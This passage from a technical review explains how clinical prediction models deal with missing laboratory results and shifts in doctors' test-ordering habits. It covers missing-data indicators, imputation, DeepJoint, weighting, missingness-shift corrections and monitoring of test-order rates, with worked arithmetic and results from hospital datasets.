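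The prediction was too low because values in the simulation were missing more often in patients who had the outcome, so the model associated complete records with lower risk. Hospitals tend to test sicker patients more, so predictions from hospital data would usually be too high instead, as they were in Groenwold's simulation. Sisk and colleagues advise against missing-data indicators when missingness depends on the outcome and the model will receive only complete data.

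van Smeden, Groenwold and Moons (2020), in *A cautionary note on the use of the missing indicator method*, object that an indicator adds an assumption to the model, namely that the reasons for missing values stay the same from development to use. This is a serious objection for hospital data, but it is not a reason to prefer mean imputation. In the example with 300 tested patients, filling with 3.0 and omitting the indicator gives wrong predictions before anything changes.

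### A separate model for each pattern

Developers can avoid filling in missing values by fitting one model to patients with a lactate measurement and another to patients without one. A new patient gets a prediction from the model that matches their record. Unlike a missing-data indicator, separate models let every other input have a different effect in each group. For instance, a fast pulse might matter more when nobody has measured the patient's lactate.

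Developers can fit each of these models using only patients with exactly the model's pattern of tests, which requires no assumption about why the others differ. The review by Sisk and colleagues also describes using everyone who has the necessary inputs. A model without lactate would then also learn from patients whose lactate was measured, ignoring the result. This provides more data but mixes patients whom doctors chose to test with patients they did not.

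The main obstacle to fitting a separate model for each missing-data pattern is the number of patterns. The 707 patients studied by Weavil and colleagues had 16 patterns, with between one and 243 patients in each. Only 117 patients were admitted to hospital, or about seven per pattern. Separate logistic regressions had an AUROC of 0.72 in the patients used to fit them, the highest of any method. In cross-validation, which tests a model on patients left out of the fitting, they had the lowest AUROC, and their predicted risks were almost unrelated to who was admitted, even with a fallback method for the rarest patterns. Simple summaries, such as the share of a patient's available measurements that were unhealthy, scored 0.60 to 0.61 in cross-validation.

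### How much better filling improves predictions

Le Morvan and colleagues proved that almost any rule for filling in missing values is good enough for a flexible model with plenty of data, which gives developers a reason not to spend much effort on imputation. But the theorem applies only to patients measured in the same way as those in the training data. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* states this condition directly.

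Even a careful filling rule can leave the sudden jumps that make a filled-in table hard to learn from. In the example where risk is the square of lactate, the model should predict 9% for a measured lactate of 3 but 13% for a filled-in 3, so the best model has to jump between two predictions at the same number. Le Morvan and colleagues suggest learning the filling rule and the prediction model together, which worked best in their simulations.

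Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for prediction*, measured how much prediction improves when imputation is more accurate, using realistic amounts of data. They took 19 public datasets, most unrelated to health, and deleted 20% or 50% of the values completely at random. They combined four imputation methods with three kinds of prediction model, and measured the accuracy of both imputation and prediction by $R^2$, the share of variation explained.

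Prediction accuracy typically rose by at most a tenth as much as imputation accuracy. For XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and predicted best in the study, it rose by at most about a fortieth as much. With half the values missing, replacing the worst imputation method with the best raised imputation $R^2$ by about 0.3, which implies a gain of at most about 0.0075 in XGBoost's prediction accuracy. These results come from deleting values at random, the most favorable case for imputation, so the benefit in hospital records is probably even smaller. When high values were more likely to be missing, better imputation helped less, and without missing-data indicators it slightly reduced the accuracy of two of the three models on average.

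Indicators improved predictions even when the gaps were completely random and contained no information about the outcome. The researchers suggest that an indicator lets a model treat a filled-in 3 differently from a measured 3. To check this, they shuffled each row's indicators, which kept the number of gaps but removed the information about which values were missing. The shuffled indicators did not help any of the models. An improvement from adding indicators is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a model has learned from clinicians' decisions.

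### Comparisons in hospital records

Sun and colleagues compared methods for handling missing data on 105,198 adult stays at Duke University Hospital. Twice a day, their models predicted whether a patient on an ordinary ward would die or move to intensive care within 12 hours. The models used age, sex, race and 12 laboratory tests. Doctors at Duke order seven of the tests only for a particular reason. Staff measured arterial pH, the acidity of blood from an artery, at least once in 52.9% of patients who deteriorated and 11.8% of those who did not.

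With such a large difference, methods that assume values are missing at random should do poorly, and drawing missing values from a distribution based on the other variables, as in multiple imputation, gave the worst results with every type of model. For logistic regression and a simple neural network, the best method was to carry the last value forward and fill the remaining gaps with normal values. For an LSTM, which reads the whole sequence of measurements, the best methods kept missing values distinct from observed ones. One sorted each result into low, normal, high or unknown, and another let the network learn its own numerical code for a missing test.

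Carrying values forward significantly worsened the LSTM's performance when combined with the four categories. The researchers think it imposed a false pattern over time. It also hides when staff did each test, which the LSTM could otherwise have learned from.

The differences were smaller in the Leuven catheter study, *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records*, which covered 30,862 periods with a catheter. Of these, 3.1% led to a bloodstream infection. The table gives the highest average AUROC each method reached over the first two weeks.

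| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fixed values with missing indicators | 0.782 |
| Median or most common value | 0.776 |
| Regression imputation | 0.768 |
| Estimates from each patient's earlier values, with indicators | 0.783 |

Indicators were also the fastest method to run. The more elaborate method in the last row raised the AUROC by only 0.001. The study's random forest imputation predicted most values much better than an average would have, so imputation failed for some reason other than the values being impossible to estimate.

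Both studies tested their models on randomly chosen patients from the same hospital and the same years as the training data. This favours indicators, because doctors' reasons for ordering tests were the same in both groups. The Leuven researchers note that their hospital rarely ordered ciclosporin, one of their predictors, after 2017. They also imagine a hospital that starts requiring nurses to tick a box for every routine check, after which a missing entry would no longer mean what it did in training. The results are good evidence for using indicators where practice is stable, but they don't show how well the models would work after such a change.

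### What reporting guidance asks for

Developers often omit the information a hospital would need to judge these choices. The Leuven researchers cite a review of 16 models for catheter infections. For 11 of them, the developers did not report how much data was missing or how they handled it. No developers discussed missing values in bedside use for any of the 16.

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* lists the minimum that developers should report, whether they use regression or machine learning. This includes how they handled missing data and their reasons for omitting any data. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* provides related guidance for data from several hospitals or studies. Under this guidance, researchers should consider whether to impute variables that an entire hospital lacks, and report how they decided.

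*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging models rather than reporting them. It has 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how they tested it, covering the patients and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. Reviewers also rate whether the patients, predictors and outcome suit the intended use. A model that depends on one hospital's ordering habits could be unsuitable for another hospital even if its analysis is sound.

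When developers report that they "used multiple imputation", they describe how they handled missing data in past patients, but a hospital also needs to know what its software will do when a new patient has no lactate result. Sisk and colleagues recommend testing a model with the same missing-data method that clinicians will use. If a doctor must enter every value by hand, developers should estimate accuracy for complete records. If the software runs in the background and fills in missing values automatically, they should test it on incomplete records, using only information that would be available at the time of prediction.

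## Training models to withstand changes in measurement

Missing-data indicators and filled-in values can help a model predict well while doctors keep ordering tests in the same way. To keep a model accurate when ordering changes, developers can train it to predict test orders as well as outcomes, give more weight to the kinds of patient doctors rarely test, train it on records with a different pattern of gaps, or penalise it for encoding who had a test. Hospitals can also change which data the model receives, or monitor test ordering for changes while the model is in use.

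These methods can be checked on the hospital that tests 80% of its 100 sick patients and 10% of its 900 well ones. After the hospital starts testing everyone, a model that uses only the test order still predicts a 47% risk for tested patients, whose true risk is now 10%.

### Predicting orders and outcomes together

A joint model describes the test results, the ordering of tests and the outcome at the same time. In the shared-effect version, an unrecorded quantity influences all three. If $u$ is how ill a patient really is, a simple model is

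$$\text{lactate} = \mu + u + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{testing rate} = \lambda_0 e^{\gamma u}, \qquad \text{death rate} = h_0 e^{\beta u}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.7$, one extra unit of severity doubles the testing rate. Frequent tests therefore raise the model's estimate of a patient's severity and the predicted risk of death. Because ordering habits have their own parameter, an analyst could in principle set $\gamma$ to zero for a hospital that moves to a fixed testing schedule and keep the rest of the model, but only if the formulas are roughly right. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues point out in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) that such models make strong assumptions about these formulas and generally can't handle large datasets.

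Their alternative, DeepJoint, replaces the formulas with neural networks. An LSTM reads each set of laboratory results, along with the mask and the time since the previous set, and summarises the history as a list of numbers, $h$. Three smaller networks use that summary:

- one predicts when the next set of results will come;
- one predicts which tests it will include;
- one predicts survival, using a neural version of the Cox model, a standard method for analysing how long patients live.

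The timing network is a point process, like the one that modelled lactate orders earlier. It outputs a cumulative rate $\Lambda(h,t)$, and the chance of another test within time $t$ is $1 - e^{-\Lambda(h,t)}$. If the cumulative rate reaches 0.7 after six hours, for example, the chance of a test by then is 50%. The training loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{survival} + \alpha\,(w_1 L_{timing} + w_2 L_{tests}),$$

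where the researchers tried $\alpha$ at 0.1 and 0.3, and the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ keep either ordering task from dominating. They then freeze the LSTM and train the smaller networks a little further. An earlier version, which Jeanselme, Peek and colleagues (2022) described in *DeepJoint*, also had a network that predicted the next test results.

The ordering networks affect the final survival prediction only by shaping the summary during training, so DeepJoint has no equivalent of $\gamma$ for a hospital to adjust. The researchers instead rely on a theorem that a network trained on several tasks is less sensitive to small changes in its inputs. If the tasks are unrelated in the sense the theorem requires, training on three would reduce the sensitivity to $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 58%, of its value with one. But the theorem covers only infinitesimal changes, and the researchers accept that differences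 between medical settings are unlikely to be that small.

### DeepJoint on weekdays and weekends

The public version of MIMIC-III hides the year of admission but keeps the day of the week, so the 2025 study used weekend admissions as a natural experiment. The study covered 31,692 intensive care patients who had each of 21 laboratory tests at least once on their first day. Patients admitted on weekdays averaged 3.3 glucose tests and those admitted at weekends averaged 2.5, while calcium tests were slightly more common at weekends.

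The researchers compared models trained on each of the two groups, using training sets of the same size and testing the models on the same patients. They scored the models by the C-index, which is similar to the AUROC but measures how well a model ranks patients by how soon they die.

| Model | Weekend patients: trained on weekends | Weekend patients: trained on weekdays | Weekday patients: trained on weekdays | Weekday patients: trained on weekends |
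|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last results only | 0.681 | 0.666 | 0.715 | 0.706 |
| Last results and test counts | 0.703 | 0.687 | 0.732 | 0.722 |
| LSTM, results only | 0.687 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 0.700 |
| LSTM with mask and time gaps | 0.693 | 0.697 | 0.721 | 0.708 |
| DeepJoint | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.724 | 0.726 |

The fairest comparison is between DeepJoint and the LSTM with the same inputs. On weekend patients, the transferred DeepJoint scored 0.703 and the LSTM 0.697, a gap much smaller than each score's standard deviation of about 0.02. On weekday patients, DeepJoint led by 0.018 and the standard deviations were only 0.006, so it probably did transfer better to weekday patients. But a much simpler model that counted each patient's tests came within 0.004 of DeepJoint's weekday score. The standard deviations also don't include variation between training runs.

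Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that ignoring the measurement process makes models transfer worse, because an LSTM given only test results lost accuracy when they transferred it. But that model still received information about the measurement process, since it took one step for each set of results and used carried-forward values, both of which can indicate how often staff tested a patient. Testing was also not the only difference between weekends and weekdays, as 15.2% of weekend patients died in hospital compared with 12.7% of weekday patients.

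The 2022 results were less stable. When the researchers trained DeepJoint on weekday patients and used it to predict deaths within a day among weekend patients, its C-index differed from that of a weekend-trained model by 0.071 without the mask as an input and by 0.004 with it. If the test set contained a tenth of the weekend patients, as in the main experiment, only about nine of those in it died within a day.

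When trained and tested on a random split of patients, DeepJoint had a C-index of 0.739, compared with 0.744 for the LSTM with the same inputs. Joint training therefore reduces discrimination only slightly when practice is stable. It is unclear whether it would still work under a change as large as universal testing, because weekends at one hospital are a mild test.

### Weighting by the chance of a test

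Developers who train only on tested patients can correct for doctors' choices about whom to test by giving each patient a weight of one divided by their chance of being tested. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients. Of the 200 with low blood pressure, 20% die, and of the 800 with normal pressure, 5% die, so overall mortality is 8%. Doctors measure lactate in 90% of the first group and 10% of the second.

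| | Tested | Deaths among tested | Weight | Patients represented | Deaths represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | 180 | 36 | 1.11 | 200 | 40 |
| Normal blood pressure | 80 | 4 | 10 | 800 | 40 |
| Total | 260 | 40 | | 1,000 | 80 |

Mortality among tested patients is 15.4%, so a model trained on them without blood pressure as an input would overestimate risk at a hospital that tests everyone. The weights bring the average predicted risk back to 8%. If the model includes blood pressure and has the right form, the weights make little difference, because patients with the same blood pressure have the same risk whether or not they were tested.

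The price is noise. If five of the 80 patients with normal pressure had died instead of four, the estimate would have been 9%. A common approximation for the number of unweighted patients that would give equally precise estimates is

$$\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2},$$

which is 122 for these 260.

Weighting becomes unreliable when doctors almost never test a group. If they tested 1% of patients with normal blood pressure, eight people would each have a weight of 100. Most likely none or one of the eight would die, making the estimated mortality 4% or 14%. The 188 tested patients would give an estimate about as precise as one from 12 unweighted patients. Developers often cap the weights to avoid such unstable estimates, but with a cap of 20 the eight would represent only 160 people instead of 800, and the estimate would average 13%. If doctors never test anyone in a group, weighting cannot represent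 that group at all.

Inverse-intensity weighting applies the same idea to repeated measurements, giving each reading a weight of one over the rate of testing at that time. Suppose staff measure a patient's lactate six times on a bad day, when it is 4.0, and once on a good day, when it is 1.5. The seven readings average 3.6, but the weighted average is 2.75, because the two days count equally.

Both kinds of weighting assume that testing depends only on recorded information, so they can't correct for tests ordered because of a concern the doctor didn't record. *Robust semiparametric inference with missing data* (2018) assumes throughout that data are missing at random, and examines how weighted estimates behave when the model of who has a measurement is wrong or some observations are atypical. It uses a study of body mass index from linked electronic records, so it concerns estimates more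 than bedside predictions. Weighting also doesn't help when a new patient has no lactate measurement, because the model still needs some way to fill in the missing value.

### Adapting to a new pattern of gaps

In 2021, a US healthcare provider's records listed 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated. National data suggested that at least 75.7% of adults in the region had received a dose, many of them presumably at pharmacies or mass vaccination sites. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would rise quickly even if no more patients had been vaccinated.

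Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, define the problem as one where patients and outcomes follow the same distribution in the old and new settings, but the process that creates missing data differs. Developers have outcomes only for the old setting and want the best predictor for the new one.

Suppose values are missing completely at random, or for reasons that depend only on variables recorded for every patient. If the data also indicate which values were measured, the best predictor using both the values and these indicators stays the same when measurement practices change. This holds at the invented hospital that orders lactate strictly by age, provided the model uses age. A model may still need retraining if it is too simple to represent the best predictor, or if the new setting has patterns of missing data that the old one lacked. The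 result does not apply to the hospital where doctors test mainly sick patients, because whether a value is missing there depends on the illness itself.

Zhou and colleagues concentrate on records without indicators, where a zero may mean either "no" or "not recorded". They assume that each true entry reaches the record with a fixed probability, $q$, unrelated to anything about the patient. Developers can't estimate $q$ from the records, since a condition that half the patients have and half the records miss looks the same as one that a quarter have and every record includes. But the ratio between settings is available:

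$$\frac{q_{new}}{q_{old}} = \frac{P_{new}(\text{entry present})}{P_{old}(\text{entry present})}.$$

If 20% of old records and 15% of new ones contain a diabetes code, the ratio of new to old is 0.75, so developers can delete a quarter of the old codes at random and train any model on what remains. When the new records are more complete, as after the change to the intake form, developers can't restore the codes missing from the old ones, but they don't need to for a linear model. The average product of an input and the outcome is multiplied by exactly this ratio, and developers can measure how the inputs relate to each other in the new records, so they can calculate the best linear coefficients with a formula.

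In a simulation, two inputs carried the same information. In the old setting, the first was missing for 90% of patients and the second for 10%, and in the new setting these rates were reversed. An unadjusted linear model had a squared error 1.26 times the variance of the outcome, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone. The formula reduced this to 0.19, close to the 0.18 of a linear model trained in the new setting. An unadjusted XGBoost model reached 0.17, so a flexible model needed no correction in this case.

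The researchers then tried the method on two eICU hospitals, with 3,006 and 2,663 patients, using linear models and the first 48 hours of data to predict death.

| Training | AUROC at first hospital | AUROC at second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| At the same hospital | 0.713 | 0.601 |
| At the other hospital, unadjusted | 0.593 | 0.576 |
| At the other hospital, with the formula | 0.540 | 0.556 |
| At the other hospital, with random deletion | 0.555 | 0.511 |

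Both corrections made the ranking worse. Zhou and colleagues say that the hospitals probably differ in their patients as well as their records, and that doctors may choose tests according to a patient's condition, which violates the assumption. A diabetes code can be rarer at one hospital because fewer of its patients have diabetes, and the ratio then corrects for a recording gap that does not exist. The method seems best suited to a sudden change in record-keeping within one hospital.

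### Deleting data during training

Developers often don't know what the new pattern will be, but they can randomly hide some recorded values during training so that the model learns to predict from many different subsets. The autoencoder by Xiang and colleagues does this in its initial training phase. After training on MIMIC-IV, it also outperformed its competitors on the PhysioNet 2012 data, which lack the five blood-pressure drugs among its inputs. This is encouraging evidence that it can handle missing columns, but weak evidence that it can handle new ordering habits, because both datasets come from the same Boston hospital. *SHIFT* (2026) reports that varying the share of hidden values made a cancer survival model more robust in a group of patients without 175 of its 197 genomic inputs, although doctors' suspicions did not determine which of those inputs were missing.

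Deleting test results at random during training cannot stop a model from treating the presence of a test as a sign of illness. Suppose doctors test a share $a$ of sick patients and $b$ of well ones, and developers hide a share $r$ of the tests. A recorded test is then $a(1-r)/[b(1-r)] = a/b$ times as common among the sick as among the well, the same ratio as before deletion. In the opening example, a model trained with half the tests hidden would still give tested patients a 47% risk, so its predictions for them would be just as wrong once the hospital tested everyone. Random deletion does prepare a model for a broken laboratory feed, which also loses results at random.

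To make the order uninformative, developers would have to delete results selectively, keeping only one in eight from sick patients. Results would then remain for 10% of both sick and well patients. But this discards 70 of the 80 results from sick patients, which are the most useful for teaching a model what a high lactate means.

Lee, Kang and Kim (2025), in *MIRRAMS*, combine random deletion with conditions on mutual information. If $X_{obs}$ is the recorded data, $X'_{obs}$ is the same data after extra deletion and $f$ is the model's prediction, they ask that

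$$I(f(X_{obs});Y) \approx I(X_{obs};Y), \qquad I(f(X'_{obs});Y) \approx I(X'_{obs};Y),$$

$$I(f(X_{obs});f(X'_{obs})) \approx I(f(X_{obs});Y).$$

The first two conditions require the predictions to keep whatever the data reveal about the outcome. The last requires the predictions before and after deletion to share that information and nothing else. Since nobody can compute these quantities directly, the researchers minimise

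$$L_1 + 15\,L_2 + 15\,L_3,$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the ordinary log losses before and after deletion. $L_3$ applies when the model is at least 95% sure of an outcome from the recorded data, and penalises it for failing to predict the same outcome after deletion.

The researchers tested MIRRAMS on ten public datasets, usually with artificial gaps in the data. The table gives average AUROCs for the tests in which values were missing not at random. CatBoost, like XGBoost, combines decision trees.

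| Missing in training, in testing | MIRRAMS | CatBoost | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, none | 0.919 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| None, 30% | 0.879 | 0.830 | 0.752 |
| 30%, none | 0.896 | 0.890 | 0.889 |
| 30%, 30% | 0.874 | 0.858 | 0.856 |

MIRRAMS has a large advantage in the second row partly because it was trained with deliberate gaps in the data, while the other models were trained without missing values. Elsewhere it led by 0.02 or less, and XGBoost scored slightly higher when 15% of training values were missing at random and the test data were complete. On complete data, removing $L_3$ lowered the AUROC by only about 0.005.

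Lee and colleagues say that the method needs no assumption about why values are missing, but it does need the extra deletion to resemble the new pattern. Random deletion can't reproduce the change when a hospital starts testing everyone. Their experiments varied how much was missing far more than who had a measurement. In the opening example, MIRRAMS would still learn the 47%, because nothing in its loss gives tested patients a different risk.

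*Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced another method, StableMiss, which reweights training examples instead. One network turns the mask into the parameters of a second network, which makes the prediction from the recorded values, so developers don't have to fit a separate model to each pattern of missing values. Because tests that always appear together in training may later appear separately, the researchers also weight the examples to make the inputs and the masks as nearly uncorrelated as possible, and penalize extreme weights. They assume that values are missing at random, or completely at random, and that the mask has no effect of its own on the outcome.

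When trained to predict house prices with half the values missing and tested with 10% missing, StableMiss had a typical error of about \$355,000, compared with \$423,000 for the next best method. But a version trained with 10% missing had an error of \$209,000. StableMiss also did no better with 10% missing than with the 50% it had trained on, where its error was \$329,000, so it did not benefit from the extra data. The study included no health records.

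### Penalising information about who had a test

DeepJoint pushes a model's internal representation to contain more information about test ordering. Other methods do the opposite and add a penalty when the representation differs between settings. Ouyang and Key (2021), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Generalization*, use roughly

$$\text{prediction loss} + \lambda \,\big\lVert \text{average of } \phi(Z) \text{ in training} - \text{average of } \phi(Z) \text{ in the new data} \big\rVert^2,$$

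where $Z$ is the representation and $\phi$ expands it into many features, so that the penalty also detects differences in spread and shape. They have one version for changes in the patients, one for changes in the mask and one for both. They report better accuracy and calibration on the new data, but developers need the inputs from the new setting before they can train. Kirchmeyer, Gallinari and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised domain adaptation with non-stochastic missing data*, address inputs that the new setting lacks entirely. Their model aligns the two settings and estimates the absent part of the representation from the old setting, where it is complete.

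The opening example gives a sense of how much a penalty could worsen predictions. A model that can use only the test order, and must make the same predictions for tested and untested patients, has to give everyone a 10% risk. This raises its log loss from 0.212 to 0.325 while testing practice stays the same. If the hospital starts testing everyone, the loss stays at 0.325, whereas without the penalty it would rise to 0.648. On these figures, the penalty lowers the expected log loss if the chance of the change is above about 26%.

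A strict penalty can do more damage when the inputs are better. Suppose a model could identify every sick patient from vital signs alone. Its average prediction would still be 47% for tested patients and 2.4% for untested ones, because doctors test the sick more often. A penalty that forced these averages together would make the model less accurate. A penalty on information about the hospital would do the same if 30% of patients had sepsis at one hospital and 70% at another. Developers can reduce the problem by penalising only the information about testing that remains once the outcome is known, $I(Z;M \mid Y)$, which is zero for the perfect model. But even this version can remove real signs of illness, because among patients who die, doctors test the sicker ones more.

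Methods for training models to withstand changes in measurement have had small measured effects on hospital data. *Causal Debiasing Medical Multimodal Representation Learning with Missing Modalities* (2025) tests a method that separates useful information from irrelevant features and from the influence of missing data, using MIMIC-IV, eICU and a dataset on Alzheimer's disease. Removing the part that handled missingness lowered performance by 1.0% with one underlying model and 0.5% with another. The correction therefore did not reduce accuracy there, but relatively little of the data was missing, and the comparison does not show what would happen after a change in practice. Jeanselme and colleagues cite two less encouraging studies of general methods for making models robust to new settings. In one, several leading methods failed to improve predictions of death across eICU hospitals, and in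 the other, such methods failed across years in MIMIC.

### Changing the data instead of the algorithm

A simpler remedy is to use only data that staff record for nearly everyone, such as age, vital signs and the admission blood count. The presence of a result then reveals little about which patients worried a doctor. British hospitals already use a score of this kind, the National Early Warning Score, which adds up points for vital signs, level of consciousness and use of oxygen. Developers should also use readings at fixed intervals, such as one every six hours, because extra readings would otherwise indicate which patients worried a nurse.

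Making a model less sensitive to changes in measurement can greatly reduce its accuracy or the number of patients it can serve. For accident victims arriving at an emergency department, Catoire and colleagues note that a model that needs every input must either leave out clinically relevant variables or serve only some of the patients. The weekend study, in which all patients had all 21 tests, gives a rough estimate of the accuracy lost by leaving out test counts. On a random split, the C-index was 0.720 with only the last results and 0.748 with the test counts added. The model without counts also did worse after the change of setting. For sepsis, the order-free comparison model at Michigan was no better than chance before treatment began.

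Developers can also end each patient's training data before treatment starts, so that a sepsis model never learns from the antibiotics. It is harder to choose an endpoint for patients who were never treated. If records of sepsis patients end after four hours and everyone else's after 48, the model will learn that short records mean sepsis. One solution is to make predictions at fixed times, such as every hour after admission, and drop any hour that follows a patient's first culture, lactate or antibiotic order. Earlier signs that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an extra blood count, would remain, and the model would have much less data on the patients who deteriorate fastest.

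Neither approach shows what untested patients' results would have been, but a hospital could find out by testing a random sample of them. In the opening example, doctors leave 830 patients untested, 20 of them sick. If the hospital tested a random 10% of the 830, it would expect to find two sick patients. Counting each as ten and adding the 80 sick patients whom doctors had already tested gives the correct total of 100. Because the hospital sets the probability of these extra tests, no patient's chance of a test is close to zero, and the weights are correct even when doctors act on signs that nobody records.

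The main obstacle is that the hospital would need to sample about 2,000 patients whom doctors would not have tested to find 50 who are sick. It could limit the burden by running the extra test on blood already taken for another purpose. It would also have to decide in advance how to act on unexpected results, since treating those patients changes the outcomes the model learns from.

### Watching order rates after deployment

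A hospital must wait weeks to learn outcomes such as death within 30 days, but it can count test orders the same day. If it admits 1,000 patients a month and normally tests 17% of them, chance alone should keep the monthly figure within about 2.3 percentage points of that, so a rise to 22% would be unlikely to be due to chance. A sudden fall to zero would more likely mean that new software had changed the test's code than that doctors had stopped ordering the test, as happened with the code for heart rate in Boston.

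The proportion of patients who have a test can stay the same while the link between missing results and patients' health changes, as in Groenwold's simulation when the gaps became random. Hospitals therefore need to check which patients have each test as well as how many do. One way is to train a model to predict test orders from the rest of the record and raise an alarm when its accuracy drops. DeepJoint already contains such a network, and Jeanselme and colleagues suggest using it to detect changes in ordering, but they did not test this in their experiments.

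Recalibration is the quickest repair after an alarm. Retraining can do more if the new measurement pattern remains informative, as it did when Pike thinned measurements at random. Until enough new outcomes are available, the hospital could switch to a model that uses only routine inputs.

Few of these remedies have a track record in clinical use. Researchers evaluated DeepJoint on stored records from one hospital, Zhou and colleagues' corrections on simulations and stored eICU data, and MIRRAMS and StableMiss mainly on data with artificial gaps. The argument for random testing and order-rate alarms is mostly arithmetic. Vital-sign scores are in daily use, but hospitals did not adopt them to solve this problem. The second Epic sepsis model comes closest to a live test, but Epic introduced local training together with a new outcome definition and model type, so nobody can tell how much the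 training contributed to the improvement.
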